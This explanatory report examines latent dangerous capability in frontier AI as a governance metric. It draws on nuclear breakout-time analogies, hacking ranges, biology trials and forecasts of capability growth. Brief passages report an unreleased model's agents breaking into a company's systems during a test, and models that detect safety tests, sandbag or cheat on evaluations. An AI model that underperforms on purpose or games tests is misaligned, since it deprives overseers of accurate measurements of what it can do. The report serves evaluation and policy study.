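# Latent Dangerous Capability in Frontier AI: Its Use as a Governance Metric and Its Effects on Deterrence and Pre-emption

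## What is meant by latent dangerous capability?

Latent dangerous capability is an ability to cause grave harm that an AI developer has in an unreleased or restricted model, or could reach soon, but has not used or released. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's rules, one way a model can reach that level is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human guidance.

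At that point the public could not use Astra, but regulators, rival companies and foreign governments had learned roughly how near OpenAI was to a dangerous capability. This raises two questions. Can a law or company policy usefully rest on a measurement of how near a developer is? And does being near deter rivals, or give them a reason to attack, steal or speed up their own work?

### Models, weights and release

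An AI model such as Astra consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers stored as computer files. A fairly short program combines a user's input with these numbers to produce text, computer code or an action. Training sets the numbers. The developer first has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward for passing tests. Nobody programs the resulting skills by hand, so a developer has to test a finished model to find out what it can do. This is how OpenAI could build Astra and still be unsure of its capabilities.

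A leading model is expensive to train but cheap to copy, and anyone with its weights and enough computing power can run it.

Developers usually release a model as a service. The user types a request, and the developer's computers run the model and send back the answer, while the weights stay on those computers. Some developers instead publish the weights, making an open-weight model, which anyone can download and the developer cannot later recall.

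Latent capabilities can still cause harm during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company before or without releasing it. Staff may use the model to write code, do research or help build the next one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two routes to severe harm, misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and notes that the danger of unauthorised actions exists during internal development too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a hacking test. According to Fortune (2026), a model that OpenAI had neither released nor named played a key role, and the company has since deactivated it.

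### Withheld, dormant and reachable capability

People use the word "latent" for three different situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A capability is *withheld* when a company has a model with that capability but keeps the model internal. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they offer the public, and that people at both companies were debating whether to deploy future models only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The size of the gap between released and unreleased models is hard to judge from her account, which relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, many of them evidently worried about their employers' course.

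Better evidence comes from what unreleased models produce. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a new theoretical line of attack on mathematical problems that underlie some encryption. Days later, on 2 December 2026, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the officials' judgement that these discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat", but could not establish whether the announcement referred to Anthropic's work. Anthropic said its result had no practical consequences for today's systems. Still, outsiders could infer something about the unreleased models from the results companies chose to share, and they had little other evidence.

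A capability is *dormant* when it is in a model's weights but ordinary use does not bring it out. This may be because nobody has yet found how to elicit it. Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. It takes skill and money, and a tester who gives a model poor tools will underestimate it. A capability may also be dormant because safeguards block it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company concluded on 1 September that Astra met the critical level, and released it two days later with strengthened protections and with the most advanced hacking functions open only to a small group of testers. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technical blog, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price, but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards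 and is available only to customers Anthropic has approved. If that is right, every Fable user is sending requests to a model that has Mythos's abilities.

How well safeguards hold depends on whether they are built into the model or run outside it. OpenAI describes several layers: refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers that screen for abuse, and later detection of suspicious activity. In OpenAI's own tests, which tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers would have to catch the rest. Only the refusals are part of the model's weights, so the classifiers and account monitoring would not constrain a thief who copied them.

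A capability is *reachable* when the developer lacks it but could gain it in a time that someone can estimate. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI held back certain large training runs for future versions of Astra, then restarted the biggest on 28 August. Before the restart, the capabilities those versions would have were reachable, because OpenAI had the method and the computers and needed only a decision and time. A competitor can reach a capability sooner by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

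A single model can pass through all of these. Astra's hacking ability was reachable before OpenAI trained it, withheld in August and, for most users, dormant from September. In August there was also a separate doubt about whether the ability existed at all. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a policy or law requires added safeguards or a halt. A near-threshold model is one that measures close to a threshold, or whose developer cannot rule out that it has crossed one. Astra was a near-threshold model for about three and a half weeks.

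Different policy questions concern different kinds of latent capability. A law that takes effect only at release does not cover withheld capability, so the dispute over what companies must report, and to whom, is mostly about models they have built but not released. Doubts about whether test results can be trusted chiefly concern dormant capability. Measuring a developer's distance from a threshold involves both dormant and reachable capability, because the tester must ask what the present model can do with better elicitation and how soon a better model will arrive. The nuclear record is relevant only to reachable capability, since the states in question did not have a bomb. A state that wants to deter a rival with an unreleased model relies on withheld capability, and theft is a danger for any model whose weights exist. A rival considering an attack would mostly be concerned with reachable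 capability, which it might still prevent.

### Nuclear latency and breakout time

The closest precedent for reachable capability is nuclear latency, the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, opens with a March 1977 announcement by the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč. He said that his country had the industry and research to meet the needs of its armed forces, and warned that it would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia already had reactors and a small plant for extracting plutonium.

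Breakout time measures this kind of latency. For nuclear weapons, it is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. A short calculation gives this time for uranium.

Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant takes in uranium as feed and splits it into a richer stream, the product, and a poorer one, the tails. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. Belfer Center's *The Iran War* lists the ways to size an enrichment task: the feed it uses up, the number of centrifuges, the electricity, and the separative work, which is the amount of sorting of heavy from light nuclei that thermodynamics requires. Engineers count this last in separative work units, or SWU. For F kilograms of feed, P of product and T of tails,

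SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each stream. The function V gives the value of a kilogram as sorted material. It is zero for an even mixture and grows as the material approaches purity in either direction.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. This is the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. To produce that from natural uranium, a plant that leaves tails at 0.3% must take in about 6,060 kg and discard about 6,035 kg. The three terms of the formula are then 49, 34,828 and 29,517, which gives roughly 5,360 SWU of work. The table below repeats the calculation for other starting materials, and its last column assumes a plant that does 4,550 SWU a year.

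| Starting material | Feed needed | Work still to do | Share of the work already done | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | none | 14 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 64% | 5 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 126 kg | 510 SWU | 90% | 6 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 98% | 10 days |

A different tails assay would change every figure somewhat, but most of the work would still come early in enrichment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, likewise estimates that enriching to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, and Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* puts 60% material over 90% of the way there.

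Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because most of the unwanted uranium-238 is removed early. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment, the level used for reactor fuel, there are 26 for every atom of uranium-235. At 60% there are two for every three, and at 90% there is one for every nine. Enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel therefore removes more than 110 unwanted atoms for each wanted one, while going from 60% to 90% removes little more than half an atom. The quantity of material also shrinks, from six tonnes to the weight of one or two large suitcases. Iran Watch concludes that a state with highly enriched stock can finish enrichment at a smaller site, which is easier to hide.

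By this measure, a stock of ordinary reactor fuel, which is legal and has an everyday use, is well over half the way to a bomb, even though 3.67% enrichment seems far from 90%.

### How the 2015 Iran deal used a one-year breakout time

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set treaty-like limits based on this calculation. Its negotiators aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. American officials had estimated that Iran was two to three months away before the deal.

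A negotiator can control three inputs to the formula: how fast the plant works, how enriched the starting material is, and how much of it there is. The deal limited all three. It allowed Iran to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, using 5,060 of its first-generation centrifuges, and to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges use), which contains about 203 kg of uranium.

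If each centrifuge does about 0.9 SWU a year, the permitted plant does about 4,550. The permitted stock is only a little over a quarter of the 740 kg needed for one bomb. Turning all of it into weapons-grade uranium would take about 530 SWU and yield 7.6 kg. The other 20 kg would have to come from natural uranium, which would take about 3,890 SWU. The total is about 4,420 SWU, or a little under twelve months of work for the plant, not counting time to rearrange the machines. Without the cap on the stock, the same plant could have finished in five months.

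The one-year breakout time was meant to give inspectors time to notice the change and other governments time to agree on sanctions, negotiation or force. Without inspections, a long breakout time would have been of little use.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and in April 2021 Iran began to stockpile uranium enriched to 60%. With the enrichment capacity the deal allowed, Iran could have turned that stock into one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in ten days.

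Breakout time covers only the production of nuclear material, which a state must still turn into a working weapon. *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that breakout time matters only once a government decides to seek a bomb, and that governments which do so are unlikely to base their plans on it. For AI, the equivalent would be the time between deciding to acquire a dangerous capability and having it, but this measure may be of little use if a thief can copy a model's weights in hours.

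### Deterrence, preventive attack and racing

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from an unwanted action by changing what the opponent expects to gain or lose from it. Fuhrmann distinguishes two kinds. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail, as with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against a German invasion, or Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the opponent if it acts. President Obama tried this in 2012 when he warned Syria of "enormous consequences" if it used chemical weapons.

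An AI model could in principle support deterrence by denial or by punishment. A model that finds and repairs flaws in a country's own software would make a rival's hacking less likely to succeed, which is denial. Threatening to use the model to hack the rival in return would be punishment.

Either way, Fuhrmann argues, the defender must be able to do what it threatens, there must be some chance that it will, and the opponent must believe that it can avoid the cost by holding back. Scholars often leave that last condition unstated. The economist Thomas Schelling described it as a promise contained in the threat: "And if you stop I won't." Kukoč's message included both the threat and the promise, since Yugoslavia would arm if attacked and would refrain if left alone. This was latent deterrence, which means discouraging an opponent through the ability to acquire a weapon soon. The promise is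 harder to make for a developer that keeps training stronger models whatever its rivals do, because a rival gains nothing by holding back. Historical studies disagree on whether being close to a bomb protected states.

Being close to a dangerous capability may also provoke an attack. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming more powerful later. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no bomb. A pre-emptive attack, in the strict sense, responds to an attack believed to be imminent. Many writers count Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 as pre-emptive, though historians dispute how imminent the threat was. Politicians often call both kinds "pre-emptive". Attacking a data centre where a rival is training a model, whether by bombing, hacking or covert damage, would nearly always be preventive, because the attacker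 fears strength the rival does not yet have. It would be pre-emptive only if the attacker thought the rival was about to use a model against it.

A developer is racing when it speeds up development at the expense of safety because it believes a rival is close. A company that works faster but tests just as thoroughly is competing rather than racing. One that cuts its testing out of carelessness alone is reckless, and news about other developers would not change its behaviour. Because racing depends on a belief about a rival, a mistaken report of the rival's progress can trigger it as readily as a true one.

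## How can a developer's distance from a dangerous capability be measured?

An inspector can calculate how far a uranium stock is from a bomb because physics determines how much work remains. AI has no such formula, so testers have to create a scale as well as measure against it. In outline, they describe a path to a particular harm, identify the step that a model would make easier, and set a threshold there. They then build tests for that step, compare the model's results with what people can do, and estimate the remaining gap.

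### Ladders and gates

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which Carter Musheno wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, uses the metaphor of a gate and a ladder to distinguish dangerous skills from merely impressive ones. A *gate* is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, such as a criminal gang or a state laboratory. Its height represents how hard it is for that actor to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. A *ladder* is everything the actor can use to climb to the gate: expertise, money, equipment, staff, and access. Most actors already have part of the ladder, and AI can add some of the missing rungs.

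To take over a company's network, attackers must find a way in, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and take control of the computers that manage the rest. A criminal gang may already have somewhere to run its software and a way to sell stolen data, but nobody skilled enough to carry out these steps. A model that can carry them out would provide the missing skill, so a sensible threshold would be something like "the model can take over a defended company network without expert help". OpenAI's critical level for hacking has this form.

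A model can explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges, so a threshold triggered by good explanations would be crossed with almost no change in who can build a bomb. But help with designing a centrifuge plant might matter to a state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry. Musheno therefore insists that a threshold specify the actor.

He would also have testers record how the model changes the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of the harm, which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. If defenders use such systems first, a successful attack requires more ability, even as attackers become more capable.

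The ladder gives no unit of measurement, because its rungs differ in size and counting the missing ones would mean little. Testers can measure particular rungs, though, and have done so in quite different ways for hacking, biology and AI research.

### Cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses two main kinds of hacking test. In one, called capture-the-flag, the model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Each task tests a single skill, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps across many machines.

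A cyber range is a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone, and it tests every stage of an attack. AISI's first corporate range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model may process up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). AISI counts the steps completed, so a failed attempt still gets a score. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

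The Last Ones has no defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. Success on it shows that a model can take over a small, weakly protected network once someone has gained access, which is well short of the threshold suggested above. AISI therefore built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with help from the security company SpecterOps.

Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research domains (groups of computers under common administration), encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts on one machine with network access and no passwords, and must obtain the stored password data of the research domain's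 main administrator. AISI told the models the goal but not how to reach it.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed on the Zero Energy cybersecurity range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

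The Astra models probably fall just short of the threshold in the example. AISI switched off their safeguards, which is the right choice when measuring what a model's weights contain. But the network had no security staff to respond, AISI had disabled one of Windows' standard password protections, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected machines from a better starting position than intended. However, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), because better tools, a larger budget or a human helper could all improve them.

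An outside test by the security firm Irregular places the limit a little differently. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular judged that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a variety of targets, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened one. GPT-6 Astra evaded detection about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, at 52% against 51%. Evasion may be the capability an attacker still lacks against a competent security team, and tests on a range without such a team provide little evidence about evasion.

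### Biology trials

For biological weapons, the harmful step takes place in a laboratory, so tests on a computer can measure only some of the steps leading to it. AISI has found that people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group succeeded, about 54% of the other group would have. Someone who can write a workable protocol may still be unable to carry it out.

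*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The target was a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught participants the methods or told them which materials to use, and assessors judged success without knowing who had used AI.

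The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. With so few successes, the trial could neither detect nor rule out a modest benefit. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

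The partial results favoured AI more clearly. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. It struggled with assembling DNA, where the models often proposed wrong sequences and materials. Overall, the models helped novices make partial progress, but few novices completed the whole task with or without them.

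If a policy set its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success, the central estimate of 1.4 would fall below it. But the interval includes 2, so a careful developer would have had to say in August 2025 that it could not rule out having crossed the threshold. Its models would then count as near-threshold on the basis of a small sample. Comparing a model with experts shows whether it could replace one, but testing whether it brings a harm within a novice's reach requires a comparison group of novices without the model. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial cannot establish how much those of late 2026 would help novices.

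### Measures of automated AI research

An AI system that does AI research could shorten its developer's distance to every other dangerous capability, because the developer would build stronger models sooner. The resulting harm is harder to specify than a network break-in. One possible harm is that the developer's models improve faster than its safeguards. A threshold might then be a specified increase in the developer's rate of progress, such as a doubling.

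One way to measure a developer's distance from automated AI research is to test its models on the skills that research needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, updated its tests in November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The gains were uneven. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays, models continued to improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as coding. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research is limited by judgment about what to try next, coding tests will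 make a developer look closer to automated research than it is.

The other way is to measure the developer's progress as a whole. METR did this inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with access to training data, computing records, results from unreleased models and staff interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but that number was also very uncertain. In informal polls, staff had estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals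 does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

On these figures, Anthropic would be at or near an illustrative threshold of doubled progress. Outsiders would have put it further away, because Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's corresponding figure was 1.9 times because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

### Turning a gap in score into a gap in time

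Breakout time is a length of time, but most test scores do not measure time. If a model scores 60% on a benchmark and the threshold is 80%, closing the gap might take one month or it might take two years. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. A higher score usually shows that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

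METR's *time horizon* measures a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR times experienced people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

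For a harmful task, 50% may be too low a bar or too high a one. An attacker who can try many times needs only an occasional success, whereas someone whose first failure would alert the victim needs reliability. The same curve gives a horizon for any chosen rate. Write p for the chance of success on a task of length L, and h50 for the 50% horizon. METR's curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · log2(h50 / L)

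where β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task doubles in length. Setting p to 0.8 makes the left side ln 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h50 × 2^(−1.39/β). If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If the level now is L0 and it doubles every D months, then after t months it is L0 × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives

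t = D × log2(threshold ÷ current level)

A model with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is log2(8/3.1) = 1.37 doublings away from a threshold of 8 hours, or one working day. The 8-hour threshold is only an example, not an official danger level. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon would reach 8 hours in about 5.7 months (1.37 × 4.2).

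With a slower doubling time of 207 days, the estimate is 283 days, about 9.3 months. The 207-day doubling time was fitted to the 50% horizon, so using it here assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate, which they do only if β stays the same from one model to the next. The table adds two more of METR's doubling times, also for the 50% horizon since 2023, and a threshold twice as high.

| Doubling time | Basis | From 3.1 to 8 hours | From 3.1 to 16 hours |
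|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 months | 80% horizon since late 2024 | 5.7 months | 9.9 months |
| 131 days | 50% horizon since 2023, enlarged set of tasks | 5.9 months | 10.2 months |
| 165 days | 50% horizon since 2023, original set of tasks | 7.4 months | 12.8 months |
| 207 days | 50% horizon, slower fit | 9.3 months | 16.1 months |

METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, and its estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The larger set lowered its estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones, which made the trend line steeper.

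In this formula, a moderate error in a model's measured level matters less than the choice of doubling time, whose effect grows with the distance to the threshold. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A model whose horizon is 20% lower than believed is log2(1/0.8), or 0.32, doublings further from any threshold, which adds only about six weeks at 4.2 months a doubling.

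AISI applies a similar method to hacking. It timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. That revision cuts the forecast time to close a gap of 1.37 doublings from 10.9 months to 6.4. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

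The strongest objection to such forecasts is that they predict performance on tests, which may overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI manages much shorter tasks in everyday work than extrapolations from METR's tests would suggest. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon on real work also grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations implied. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts about research, but it carries less weight for hacking, where much of the real work resembles the test because an attacker either gets into the system or does not. Zero Energy's early fall is evidence that forecasts can also underestimate AI.

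### The distance for a model, a developer and a state

"How far away is it?" has a different answer depending on who is meant to close the gap.

A single model's weights stay the same, so only better elicitation can bring it closer to a dangerous capability. Testers can close this gap in days or weeks by giving the model better tools, more attempts or a larger budget. AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens on each hacking task to compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and it solved the last one on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers seven sets of tests, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. On several of them, including hacking and mathematics, scores rose well past the point where published tests normally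 stop, and newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets. A low-budget test may therefore overstate a model's distance from a threshold, by more with each generation. McFadyen and colleagues propose reporting a curve of performance against computing used instead of a single score. A regulator could then read off the model's performance at the budget of the attacker it has in mind.

For a developer, the gap is the time until its next stronger model, usually some months. It depends on the chips, data and staff the developer already has. Between releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September and AISI's announcement on 1 December, OpenAI produced a successor that solved Zero Energy in about a third of the median time and for 40% of the cost. If METR is right about the acceleration at Anthropic, a gap that would have taken Anthropic a year to close at its earlier pace now takes about six months.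 The doubling times in the table come from public models of several developers and may be too long for the leading developer.

A state's distance from a dangerous capability is the length of its quickest route to it. If a domestic company already has the capability and the government can compel access, the distance may be close to zero, whatever the state's own laboratories can do. A state without such a company can try to build one, which takes chips, engineers and probably years, or it can use other people's models. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027, and any state with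 enough chips could run it. A successful run on Zero Energy costs a few hundred dollars, so a few attacks would not need many chips, though a large campaign would need many more.

One company's distance from a threshold can be a badly misleading guide to how soon any company will reach it. A government might learn that its leading company is six months from a threshold and conclude that it has six months to prepare, when a foreign company has already crossed it.

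### Safety buffers

Testing takes time and is not continuous, so a model can cross a threshold between two tests. A safety buffer is a margin meant to prevent this. The developer sets an alert level far enough below the threshold that a model under the alert level at one test cannot cross the threshold before the developer has tested again and acted on the result.

The doubling time fixes how large the margin must be. If a developer tests every Δ months and needs s months to put safeguards in place, then

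alert level = threshold × 2^(−(Δ + s)/D)

With the example threshold of 8 hours, tests every three months, one month to act and a doubling time of 4.2 months, the alert level is about 4.1 hours. The model at 3.1 hours is below that level today. At the next test in three months it would be at about 5.1 hours, above the alert level, and the developer would have about 2.7 months before it reached 8 hours. If the doubling time were 207 days, the alert level could be about 5.3 hours. A developer unsure which rate applies should use the faster one, because a false alarm would only mean doing some work on safeguards early.

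Tests scheduled by date can miss a jump in capability. A developer can instead test each time training has used a set amount of additional computing power, or test several versions of the model during training. For example, the later version of Mythos Preview did better than the earlier one on The Last Ones and also solved AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had never finished. OpenAI's assessment of Astra moved from doubt to the critical level in under four weeks, a period that quarterly tests could have missed entirely.

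Buffers also need a test that shows partial progress. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed an average of half the 32 steps before any model finished, which gave a warning. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and the Astra models passed every run they completed. Someone who looked only at whether a model solved the range would have seen no approach to the threshold, and no alert level would have given a warning.

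## How far can those measurements be trusted?

A measurement can understate or overstate how close a developer is to a dangerous capability. Safeguards come late if it understates this, while an overstatement leads the developer to pay for safeguards it does not yet need and may cause rivals to react to a capability that nobody has. Testers can make either mistake, and with one model in 2026 they could not tell which one they were making.

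### Scores that come out too low

One cause of low scores is the *elicitation gap*, the difference between a model's test performance and what it could do with the best available prompting, tools and computing budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI ability, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about only one test setup.

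ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize, shows how large the gap can be. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules by trying things. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness, the software that connects a model to the test, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game record once it grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old records, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same weights and a sixth of the output. The games are harmless, but a harness can lower a model's score on a hacking test in the same way.

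The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its harness by saying a uniform setup makes comparisons between companies fair. That is a good reason when ranking models, but testers trying to find out whether a model is dangerous should want the strongest setup a capable attacker could build.

GPT-6 Astra's results varied even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across all settings. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so a tester cannot assume that the more expensive run gives the better estimate.

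A model can also become more capable than its tests showed if a developer or customer later gives it better tools or trains it further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, scored one policy at only 25% for how it accounts for such gains. A safety buffer has to cover these gains as well as the arrival of the next model.

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, can also distort these measurements. On 3 December 2026 OpenAI announced that its newer models can often do this, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains the worry that such a model will give the answers testers expect. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tools for measuring this ability, a model may deliberately underperform on a capability test,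 which researchers call sandbagging and which lowers its score, or it may use its knowledge of the test to cheat, which raises it. *EvalDetectBench* also cites evidence that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about its tests through training aimed only at making it more capable, so a developer can produce a test-aware model unintentionally.

OpenAI's announcement mostly concerned tests of how models behave, which can unexpectedly make models look less careful than they are. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI found that models more inclined to reason about tests heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases.

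Checking for sandbagging takes access that outsiders rarely have. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. These checks work only if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing and the developer answers fully.

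### Scores that come out too high

A test may be easier than the harm it stands for. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself acknowledges. A computer can score every task, nobody else takes part, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. For an intruder in a company's network, mistakes have very serious consequences. Witkin also objects that the human completion times used to calculate the time horizon come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers.

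*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) accepts much of this criticism but points out that unrealistic tests can err in either direction. A model may do well on a benchmark without having the skill being tested, or fail because of an obstacle unrelated to that skill.

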